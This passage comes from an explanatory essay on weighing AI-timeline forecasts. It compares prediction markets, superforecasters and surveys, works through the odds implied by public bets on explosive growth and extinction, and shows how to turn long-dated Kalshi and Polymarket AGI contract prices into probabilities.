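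Servan-Schreiber, the lead author, worked for NewsFutures, which had an interest in showing that play money was good enough. Still, he and his co-authors give a sensible reason why it might be. Real money encourages people to do research and to bet more when they are confident, but it also gives more influence over the price to the rich, who may have inherited their wealth or earned it through skills unrelated to forecasting. On NewsFutures, traders could get rich only by forecasting well. Some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, which they could use to bid for monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The co-authors suggest that the advantages of real and play money may cancel out.

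Other researchers soon found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sport. They used a sequential test, which adds evidence event by event until it is strong enough to decide. Both results could be right. The media cover football so thoroughly that fans already know most of what matters, so a cash reward can't add much, but it might on questions that take research. This is only a guess, but AI timelines are clearly more like the questions that take research. The reward for researching them would also arrive much later than the reward for researching next month's news.

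### Exchanges compared with economists and superforecasters

Trading on Kalshi and Polymarket has grown enough for researchers to compare real-money prices with other forecasts of the same events. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a preliminary Federal Reserve paper, compares Kalshi's prices with Bloomberg's survey of forecasters, who don't lose money if they are wrong. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, on the day the official figure came out. Core inflation excludes food and energy.

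| Statistic | Bloomberg survey | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Kalshi's forecasts were more accurate than the survey's on headline inflation, and there was little difference between the two elsewhere. The researchers tested the mean, median and mode of Kalshi's distribution on two measures of error for each economic statistic, making 18 comparisons. Three favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, all for headline inflation, and only one of those passed the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about two differences at the 10% level. Kalshi's traders also had more information, since they could read the survey before trading and could trade until the statistic was released.

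On interest rates, Kalshi was about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters 150 days before a decision. Just before each Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's median forecast was correct every time, which was significantly better than the price of interest-rate futures. But people who trade futures stake money too, so the comparison can't show whether stakes help. This result also depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were unsure whether the cut would be a quarter or half a percentage point, and Kalshi leaned towards the larger cut, which was correct. A futures price gives only a mean, which falls between the possible outcomes whenever traders are unsure. Kalshi's mean had the same average error as the futures, 0.010 points.

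Superforecasters have done better than Polymarket, a real-money exchange, in at least one comparison. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the probabilities that each gave to a rise, a cut or no change in interest rates at 25 meetings of four central banks. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters' Brier score, averaged by meeting, was 0.102, and Polymarket's was 0.126. The superforecasters were also ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts.

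The effective sample is much smaller than 1,756 because all the daily forecasts for a meeting share one outcome. With 25 meetings, the gap of 0.024 would be at least two standard errors only if its standard deviation across meetings were about 0.06 or less, and Karvetski doesn't report that figure. The central banks were also responding to some of the same economic news, which shrinks the effective sample further. Karvetski didn't pick favourable dates, since he included every meeting and day for which both sources had forecasts, but central bank decisions are a subject on which his company already advertised a good record.

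In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Aaron Brown reworked the comparison and calculated that placing 6,393 one-dollar bets on Polymarket, always siding with the superforecasters against the price, would have made $477. The best mixture of the two forecasts gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters and 40% to Polymarket, and it was more accurate than either alone. A mixture chosen after the outcomes are known can't be less accurate than the better forecast, because it could give that forecast all the weight. Still, a best weight of 40% on the less accurate source suggests that the traders knew something the superforecasters had missed. The pattern was similar for football, where betting on either site according to the other's prices would have made money before fees.

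On ForecastBench, by contrast, nobody had clearly beaten the market price, so the superforecasters' win on central banks may not extend to other subjects.

### Bigger stakes did not guarantee better prices

Exchanges with larger stakes are not always more accurate. *Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, examined more than 2,500 markets on American politics during the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. It found that on the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt favored the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt restricted the size of positions, while Polymarket, the largest of the three, let people bet almost without limit.

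Kalshi's spokesman objected to this measure in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, saying that the right test is calibration and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. His objection has some merit, because the percentages depend on which markets an exchange lists. A perfectly calibrated exchange would be right 60% of the time if it listed only close races with favourites at 60%, and almost always if it listed only near-certainties. The exchanges did not all list the same markets, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard their questions were. But calibration isn't a full test, since it leaves out resolution.

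Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't the paper's main point. Contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In an efficient market, traders would quickly remove such gaps by buying each side wherever it was cheaper. But these arbitrage opportunities peaked in the final two weeks, when the most information was available. In 58% of Polymarket's markets on the national presidential race, price moves tended to reverse the next day, which suggests that traders were often reacting to one another.

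One trader could also have a large effect on the price. DL News reports that a man identified as Théo had $42 million in bets on a Republican victory across four accounts, and at one point held more than 20% of all the shares that would pay out if Trump won. The largest holder on Harris's side had 7%. Théo was right, but a single election can't show whether his judgement deserved so much more weight than everyone else's.

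Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* found that poll-based models, which had no money behind them, gave Trump too low a chance, that prediction markets tended to give him too high a chance, and that prices of options on the American stock market did best. This favours at least one kind of staked forecast over the unstaked models, but the comparison covers only one event.

### Who takes part, how much they trade, and on which questions

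These field studies compare existing groups, so differences between the people in them may explain results that seem to be due to money. Exchanges attract gamblers, professional traders and people with strong opinions. Bloomberg surveys forecasters for an audience of investors, and Good Judgment selected its panel for accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the Brier score by 0.045, three times as much as replacing the market with a poll. A difference in accuracy between selected people and an open exchange could therefore easily come from selection rather than stakes.

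Thin trading can make a market's price less accurate than its traders' beliefs. If few people are active, the last price may be days old, and somebody with new information may find nobody to trade with. In the experiment where traders also stated their beliefs, prices did worse relative to those beliefs when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide. Heavy trading is also a problem when a few people do most of it. Even in that play-money market, ten of the 535 traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. An AI timeline market with a handful of active traders could have both problems, and its price would then be weak evidence of what a large group of motivated people believes.

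The choice of questions also affects the result. Exchanges list events that many people want to bet on and that resolve soon, and researchers can compare staked and unstaked forecasts only where both exist. For example, Polymarket had no forecasts for the Federal Reserve's meeting of 30 April and 1 May 2024, so Karvetski had to leave it out. Most of the evidence therefore concerns elections, sport and economic statistics, which reporters follow closely. On those subjects, people without a stake can easily get good information and look up the market price. A survey might do well partly because its respondents had seen the odds, and they would have no odds to see on a question with no market.

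### From months to decades

The questions in the Good Judgment Project had a median length of 82 days, and three-quarters lasted 153 days or less. A ten-year AGI forecast spans about 45 times as long as the median question. Kalshi's record on interest rates covers roughly the five months before each decision, and the football prices were recorded a few hours before kick-off. Atanasov and colleagues leave long-term trends and rare events to future research.

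Within that range, the evidence favours polls as the horizon gets longer. In the experiment with both prices and stated beliefs, prices were better by 0.042 just before a question resolved, when buyers' and sellers' offers were close together. This advantage shrank by 0.014 for each additional month before resolution, so the two were level at about three months. The trend can't continue to ten years, since prices would then be worse by more than 1.6 on a scale that stops at 2, but the experiment doesn't show where it levels off.

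The cause of the decline matters for AI timelines. The polls' early advantage came mostly from better resolution, and both methods were poorly calibrated early on. The researchers also found that adding the beliefs expressed in orders nobody had accepted didn't improve the forecast. So although traders' reluctance to tie up money for long may distort long-dated prices, the polls' advantage might remain even in a market that paid interest on stakes. Nobody has tested this over decades.

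Long horizons are a problem for polls too, because their good results depended on giving more weight to people who had scored well on earlier questions of the same kind. Without those weights, and before the final adjustment that moved forecasts away from 50%, the most recent stated beliefs scored 0.249, worse than the market's 0.227. A poll about AGI has to take its weights from other questions or do without them. If skill on those questions doesn't carry over, the poll may perform more like the unweighted one, and the tie between polls and markets would not be a reliable guide to which to trust.

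## Reading a personal bet or a reputation at risk

Nearly everyone who publishes AI timelines has a reputation to lose, and some also bet against named opponents. A bet seems to be better evidence of what someone believes than a stated opinion, because people who don't believe what they say should expect to lose money. In *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok recalls his own quip that "a bet is a tax on bullshit". But taking a bet shows only that someone's probability is above or below a certain figure, and that figure depends on how much the money would matter to them in each outcome.

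### What the 2026 growth bet reveals

Tabarrok was writing about a bet that five people made on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI will cause explosive economic growth by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) splits the bet into three pairs, all at odds of 4 to 1.

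| Fast-growth side | Stake | Sceptical side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year. Growth is measured from the highest level recorded at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The fast-growth side collects as soon as a quarter meets these terms, while the sceptics have to wait until early 2034.

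All the sums rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money in escrow, where a neutral party would hold it until the result is known, so payment depends only on the losers' concern for their reputations.

The terms give an "implied probability" of 20%, but this isn't anyone's forecast. Let *p* be a bettor's probability of fast growth, and let *k* be the value to that bettor of a dollar in the fast-growth world, relative to a dollar in the slow one. For each dollar at risk, someone on the fast-growth side gains 4k with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − p. The bet is worth taking if 4kp > 1 − p, or

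p > 1/(1 + 4k)

The sceptic's position is the mirror image, so the sceptic should accept if *p* is below 1/(1 + 4k).

| Value of a dollar in the fast-growth world (k) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 56% |

The 20% in the terms is the break-even probability for someone who values a dollar equally in both worlds. If that describes all five people, MacAskill's probability could be anything above 20% and Moll's anything below it, so they might disagree by two percentage points or by ninety. A refusal at other odds would narrow the range. If MacAskill had turned down the same bet at 2 to 1, where the break-even is 33%, his probability would be between 20% and 33%.

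With *k* at 0.2, a sceptic who gives explosive growth a 50% chance could still take Moll's side. For each dollar she might win, she expects to gain 0.5 × 1 and lose 0.5 × 4 × 0.2, a profit of 10 cents. Someone offered the other side of the bet would have to refuse it at the same probability. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could therefore take opposite sides if just one of them expected money to lose its value.

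Large stakes also move the threshold. Suppose a sceptic's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same to her. If losing would cost her a fifth of her savings, she should accept the bet only if she puts the probability below 18%, rather than 20%. If it would cost her half, she should accept only below 14.5%. Ho risked five times as much as Moll, but a reader can't tell whether Ho was more confident without knowing how rich each of them is.

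### What a dollar is worth if growth explodes

Indexing the stakes to consumer prices lets the winner buy the same goods whatever inflation does, but those goods may matter less to a winner who has become richer. Under the same assumption of logarithmic satisfaction, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. One year of 15% growth, shared equally, would lower *k* only to 1/1.15, or 0.87, and raise the break-even probability to 22%. A *k* of 0.2 therefore requires something more drastic, such as owning assets that have risen fivefold or facing a serious risk of never collecting.

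The value of a dollar could also rise. Someone who loses half their income because AI has replaced them would have a *k* of about 2, and could sensibly join the fast-growth side at 12%. For MacAskill, the value depends on what AI safety charities could still achieve after growth had taken off. They might need money most then, or they might be too late to change much.

Matthew Barnett, who has taken part in several AI bets, made two in 2023 on economic growth that handle this problem differently. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the terms of both. Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any single year before 2043. He staked $500 against Caplan's $2,000, and $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders, whose version also counts a 30% jump in energy use. Each sum grows or shrinks with the value of large American companies' shares since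 July 2023. Caplan explained that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial amount in 2043.

If shares end up worth five times as much in the fast-growth world as in the slow one, the winner there gets five times as many dollars. That cancels a *k* of 0.2 and brings the break-even back to 20%. The adjustment works only if ordinary shareholders get their part of the gains. If most of the profits go to unlisted companies, for example, an index of listed shares will compensate the winner too little.

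These are also bets on growth, and a person could expect AGI soon without expecting growth this fast. Caplan argues that real-world bottlenecks, especially political ones, will hold AI back, since getting the right building permits alone can take a decade. Even some very optimistic forecasts fall below the growth threshold in the 2026 bet. According to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that American growth will rise to between 10% and 15%. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, total growth of 15% comes to 14.4% per person, just below the threshold, so a reader who fully believed Amodei could still take Moll's side.

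### Paying the pessimist first

Some people expect money to become useless to them. Daniel Kokotajlo once put a 50% chance on AI passing a "point of no return" by 2030, after which nobody could do much to influence the outcome. He argued that money was valuable to him only before then, so a bet that paid out later was worth almost nothing, however good the odds. In the formula, *k* is zero and the break-even probability is 100%. A reader therefore could not infer from his refusal to bet on short timelines how likely he thought they were.

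The usual response is to pay the pessimist in advance. Caplan (2017) sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he gets to use the money beforehand and never repays it.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger version. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Two years later, Colbourn accepted a smaller bet from Caplan. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes it as a much better deal for Caplan than the original. Grilo and Caplan each double their money if the world survives, but over very different periods.

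| Prepaid bet | Paid now | Repaid if the world survives | Equivalent yearly interest, above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to January 2028 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | $250 | $500 | at least 19% |

If Colbourn valued a euro now and a euro in 2028 equally, the bet would be worth taking only if he gave extinction at least a 50% chance. In the discussion under Grilo's post he put it at 50% to 60%, which is consistent with taking the bet. But several readers pointed out that he could have taken out a loan instead. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after extinction either, so anyone who can borrow at less than 21% above inflation does better with the loan, whatever they think about AI. Kokotajlo made the same objection to prepaid bets.

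Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and so couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, which might rise above 15%, but even that was probably cheaper than the bet. He said his main motive was signalling, and that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028.

The optimist's side is no easier to read. Grilo thought his investments would grow by about 20% after inflation over the same period, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average. That isn't a bound on his probability of survival, because his investments would also be worthless if everyone died. He only needed a 60% chance that Colbourn would pay, assuming they were both alive. Grilo himself puts the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million, but somebody who put it at 30% and meant to save the money anyway could have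 accepted the same terms. Caplan saw his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation. (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to the bond market as a whole.)

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that his side of the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view either. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's ability to win by having him bet on the world's survival.

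Prepayment also creates a risk of default, which is greatest with the most sincere pessimists. Someone certain that the world will end in 2027 has no reason to save for a repayment in 2028. Escrow would protect the optimist but defeat the purpose of paying first. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have €10,000 less to spend before the deadline than without the bet. One participant in the discussion suggested using a house as security, but another had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce the contract.

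Caplan remarks that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 60% still has a 40% chance of having to live with the debt, and few lenders offer much more than a borrower can put up as collateral.

### Who judges, and why people bet

Bets on survival are at least easy to judge. If biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth in 2030, Caplan wins. Other AI bets depend on someone's opinion. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay $5,000 if AI drastically changes the world economy, for good or ill, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself decides whether this has plausibly happened. Karnofsky must trust his opponent to rule fairly two decades from now, so the odds he accepted partly reflect that trust.

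All these doubts affect the side betting on an early date more. To win a bet on AGI by 2030, that side needs AGI to arrive, a judge to recognise it in time, and an opponent who is able and willing to pay. If a forecaster puts the chances of these at 60%, 80% and 80%, each conditional on the ones before it, her chance of collecting is 38%, so she would be right to refuse an even-odds bet even though she thinks AGI by 2030 is likely.

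The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet on AI progress because they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions. According to Marcus, both will donate their full stakes to charity whoever wins, and the winner just gets to choose where his own money goes. Each mainly risks his reputation, so the size of his donation is weak evidence of how confident he is.

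### The benchmark bet that ended early

One well-known bet on AI timelines has already paid out. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded by offering to bet that no more than one of seven things would happen before a deadline:

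- a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exams;
- a score above 90% on the contest problems in MATH, without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on competition-level programming problems;
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a training run costing $1 billion, or using more than 10³⁰ calculations;
- a robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed;
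- Tesla cars that drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They made two bets. Tomás B. staked $500 against their $500, with a deadline at the start of 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline at the start of 2030. If money keeps its value, Helm-Burger's side made sense only for someone who thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more of the events would happen by 2030.

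Barnett then wrote that he thought he had a more than 50% chance of losing the 2030 bet, and had taken it because the odds were in his favour. A reader who knew only that he had taken the sceptic's side would probably have guessed a much lower figure. By the summer, after a Google model had made a big advance on MATH, he put his chance of losing at 75%, which was exactly the break-even point.

The terms also didn't test the claim that had provoked them. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to accept a bet that needed 50% or 75%, unless the seven events were much more likely than dangerous AI. Barnett thought they were, because they fell well short of AGI. Some readers replied that an AI could take over the world without ever being able to wash dishes. Others complained that Helm-Burger's side would earn only 33% in almost eight years. (Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had offered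 to replace a long bet with a series of two-year contracts, partly because incentives are weak over long periods.)

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before the later deadline, and both paid. Barnett didn't think he had formally lost yet, but he was nearly sure he would and thought any win would be a technicality. Helm-Burger accepted the money on the condition that he could return it if things turned out differently. By 2025 AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the dishwashing or driving conditions.

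The result is better evidence about the benchmarks than about AGI. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple, and that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a small and outdated model. As a result, he moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. He later called it a bad bet even for someone with medium or long timelines, and was surprised that more people hadn't accepted it.

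In July 2023, four months after conceding, Barnett bet on explosive growth against Caplan and Sanders. His views had changed in between, but switching sides didn't require a large change, because at 4 to 1 odds he needed only a 20% chance of explosive growth over two decades to break even.

### When only the best forecaster wins

In an online discussion about betting at Econlib (2010), one reader argued that an academic's reputation is worth considerably more than the half a day's pay that a typical $100 bet puts at risk. The same applies to many AI forecasters. But audiences remember whoever was most strikingly right, so their rewards are more like a contest with a single prize than a proper scoring rule.

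Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and only the one with the best score will win a prize. If all ten report 30%, they tie and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them says 29%, she beats the other nine whenever the milestone doesn't arrive. Her chance of winning rises to 70%, so honest reporting by all ten isn't stable.

One stable outcome is for three people to say 100% and seven to say 0%, even though all ten believe the probability is 30%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize, since the three share a 30% chance and the seven share a 70% chance. Nobody gains by changing their forecast. Someone who moved from 0% to 100% would share the 30% chance with three others and have a 7.5% chance of winning, and someone who went back to an honest 30% would never win.

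The average of the ten reports is still 30%, so a reader who weighted everyone equally would get the right answer. A reader who gave all the weight to the winners after the event would be trusting people who knew no more than the losers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a related result that a simple average of forecasts from people playing to win is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. That result assumes a particular division between public and private information, and better methods of combining forecasts can make good use of honest reports.

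Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the only best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better chances. With *n* forecasters, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is one minus the Brier score. Suppose Ada reports 30% and her rival reports 10%.

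| | Ada's chance of the prize | Rival's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 66% | 34% |
| Milestone doesn't arrive | 46% | 54% |

If Ada believes 30% and reports it, her overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 66% + 0.7 × 46%, or 52%. If she reported 100% instead, her chance would fall to about 28%. Her report affects only her own score, and the formula adds that score to things she can't control, so the report with the best expected score also gives her the best chance of winning.

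Because the prize is awarded by lottery to keep forecasts honest, luck decides much of the result. On a single question with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among a hundred would win at most 2% of the time. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

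That guarantee requires independent questions, and forecasters who wouldn't change their forecast on one question after learning the outcome of another. AI questions meet neither condition, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. The informal contest for public attention also has no organiser who could introduce a lottery, so the incentive to exaggerate remains.

### Why other forecasters stay close to the consensus

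A forecaster whose clients judge her over many years may have the opposite incentive. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared the two situations. In a contest with one prize, forecasters differ from each other too much. When they instead want to seem well informed, and their audience assumes they report honestly, they move their forecasts towards what everyone already expected.

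Suppose the consensus date for AGI is 2045, and a forecaster's own research points to 2030. If she trusts the two equally, her honest forecast is halfway between, in the middle of 2037. Her audience knows she weights them equally, so it can work out the 2030 date from her forecast. When AGI arrives, the audience will judge her research by how close that date was.

She thinks the most likely outcome is 2037, so she wants people to believe that her research pointed to 2037. To give that impression, she has to report 2041, halfway between 2037 and 2045. Her honest forecast was already closer to the consensus than her research result was, and concern for her reputation moves her report closer still.

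An audience that understands this will stop taking exact dates literally. Forecasters then do better with vague statements, such as "within a few decades", that reveal roughly what they found. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the resulting forecasts are imprecise but no longer lean towards the consensus.

Both incentives probably affect AI timelines, though for different people. An unknown writer gains a lot from being the only one who named the right year, and loses little by being wrong along with hundreds of others. An established expert has more to lose from a miss. If so, a cluster of expert forecasts around 2045 may provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, and a startling forecast from a newcomer may be more extreme than what the newcomer believes.

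Even a perfect betting record can reflect how a person chose the bets. Caplan had won every public bet he had made by 2017, but one reader of his post thought his skill lay in finding people willing to make bad bets. Another pointed out that anyone could win ten bets by finding ten economists who expected runaway inflation. A record like this is weak evidence of skill unless it includes the odds. In 2023 Caplan wrote that he would probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about AI.

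### Forecasts by company leaders

The people who run AI companies have a more direct interest in their own forecasts. Investors, customers and recruits all respond to how soon these leaders expect powerful AI, so a leader can profit from predicting an early date long before anyone can check it. Any loss of reputation comes years later and may be small if the company has grown rich in the meantime. Owning shares doesn't give leaders the same incentive to be accurate as a bet does, because shares rise when other people believe the forecast, whether or not it is true.

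Many of their statements also carry little risk of being wrong. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports an October 2026 speech in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year. The figure comes from the highest of three scenarios Anthropic had published.

| Anthropic scenario | American output in 2030 | Gain over a world without AI |
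|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

Clark admitted that the number sounds far-fetched, and the scenario isn't a prediction. He attached a condition and gave no probability, so nobody can mark him wrong if output reaches $35 trillion. Elon Musk has put more of his reputation at risk. The Korea Times reports that he expects AI to double American growth to more than 4% next year, which readers can check against official statistics fairly soon.

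A reader can allow for a leader's incentives by asking how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within three years with a probability of 90% if it were that close, and 60% if it weren't. His prediction multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who started at 20% should move to 27%. An outsider with nothing to sell and less information might make the same prediction with a probability of 60% if AGI were close and 20% if it weren't. Her prediction would triple the odds and move the same reader from 20% to 43%. A leader's announcement that AGI is further off than he had thought could be more informative than either, since it may cost him money.

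However, insiders know more because they see models before release, know how much computing power their companies have ordered, and can watch how much of their own research AI is already doing. Company leaders did well in Todd's 18-month comparison, so a reader who had ignored them because of their financial interests would have done worse.

Survey evidence doesn't settle how much of the insiders' optimism comes from knowledge. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* discusses a survey in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the effects of AI on the American economy. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, only the industry insiders expected growth of more than 4% a year. Klement suspects that the AI experts' greater optimism is partly "talking your own book", or promoting what one has invested in.

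Self-interest is only one possible explanation for the insiders' optimism. They might know something outsiders don't, or people who already expected AI to transform the economy may have been keener to work in the industry. The survey also included only 27 industry specialists. An employee filling in a questionnaire has less to gain from exaggeration than a chief executive addressing investors, so at least some of the optimism is probably sincere, though it could still be wrong.

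Insiders should have the largest advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next year or so, because they can already test some of those systems. Their advantage should be smaller for economic growth, which depends on regulators, customers and industries that AI companies know no better than anyone else. In the Korea Times article, an Oxford researcher argues that much economic activity consists of work such as care, construction and hospitality, where AI will have little effect. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. An unpublished result at Anthropic might show that AI will soon be able to do most legal work, but not how quickly courts and law firms will allow it.

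## Reading market prices: event contracts and interest rates

A market price is public and combines the trades of hundreds or thousands of people, whereas a personal bet reflects the circumstances of the two people who make it. A winning event contract on Kalshi or Polymarket pays one dollar. Reading a "yes" price of 15 cents as a 15% probability is often accurate enough if the contract settles tomorrow, but it can be badly wrong if the contract settles in three years. The following steps turn a long-dated price into a probability.

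1. Read the rules, and note who has to do what by which date.
2. Look up what it costs to buy each side, "yes" and "no".
3. Adjust both prices for the time that traders have to wait for their money.
4. Check the result against how often similar contracts at that price have paid out.
5. Convert the probability of the contract's event into the probability of the AI milestone.

### What the AGI contracts pay out on

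Kalshi's main contract on AGI pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by a given date, and OpenAI is the source used to settle it. These rules appear in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contract. Polymarket's version accepts an announcement by OpenAI or any official representative, and allows a consensus of credible news reports as further evidence. Neither contract requires an AI system to pass a test.

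The prices below come from Solflare in April 2026 and from The Information, a technology news site, in late 2025.

| Venue | Event | When quoted | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2026 | late 2025 | 11% to 15% |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | April 2026 | 15% |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | April 2026 | 26% |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | April 2026 | 44% |
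| Manifold (play money) | AGI arrives before 2036 | late 2025 | about 50% |

Taken together, Kalshi's three prices imply that if OpenAI hasn't announced AGI by the end of 2026, there is a 13% chance it will do so in 2027 (11 points out of the remaining 85). The equivalent chance for each of the following two years is also about 13%. Traders seem to expect the yearly chance to stay steady rather than peak in a particular year.

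Few people have traded on this question. By June 2026, 504 people had traded $78,000 on the 2026 contract, and open offers were worth about $9,000, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades. By contrast, bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025. Most of the money on Kalshi is bet on sport, which makes up 81% of its monthly volume according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

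A contract on an announcement can differ from a contract on AGI in both directions. OpenAI could announce AGI when most experts disagree, or another company could get there first. On two Manifold markets, traders made Google DeepMind the favourite to develop AGI first. Let *a* be the chance that OpenAI makes the announcement by the deadline if AGI has arrived, and *b* the chance that it makes one if AGI hasn't. Then

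P(AGI) = (P(announcement) − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the probability of an announcement is 15% and *a* is 50%.

| Chance of an announcement without AGI (b) | Implied probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 14% | 3% |

The probability of AGI that a reader infers from the contract's price depends mostly on how freely they think OpenAI would use the word "AGI". A reader with no opinion on that can't infer a probability, even if the price is accurate. Manifold's question avoids this problem because it is about AGI itself, although someone still has to decide whether AGI has arrived.

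### The displayed price may not be a real offer

Trading sites often show a single percentage that nobody can trade at. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* lists several ranges for the company's value when it first sells shares to the public. For the range from $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, the site displayed 18%. But "yes" cost 21 cents and "no" cost 85 cents, so buying both cost $1.06 for a pair that pays exactly $1.

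An offer to sell "no" at 85 cents amounts to an offer to buy "yes" at 15, because a "yes" and a "no" together always pay a dollar at settlement. So "yes" sellers could get 15 cents and "yes" buyers had to pay 21. The displayed 18% was only the midpoint, so the range of 15% to 21% is a better starting point. Traders had exchanged about $127,000 on that one outcome, more than on Polymarket's whole AGI contract for 2026.

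### What traders charge for waiting

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents, though traders presumably thought the chance of a return was below 4%. Anyone who spent $1,000 on "no" would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money with Polymarket for most of the year, and a savings account might have paid as much.

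Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, use this example to explain what they call settlement discounting. They write the price of a contract as

price = probability × D, where D = e^(−rt)

Here *t* is the time in years until the winner can collect, and *r* is the yearly return traders want for waiting. That return covers the interest they could earn elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having the money, and the risk that the site fails or settles the question wrongly.

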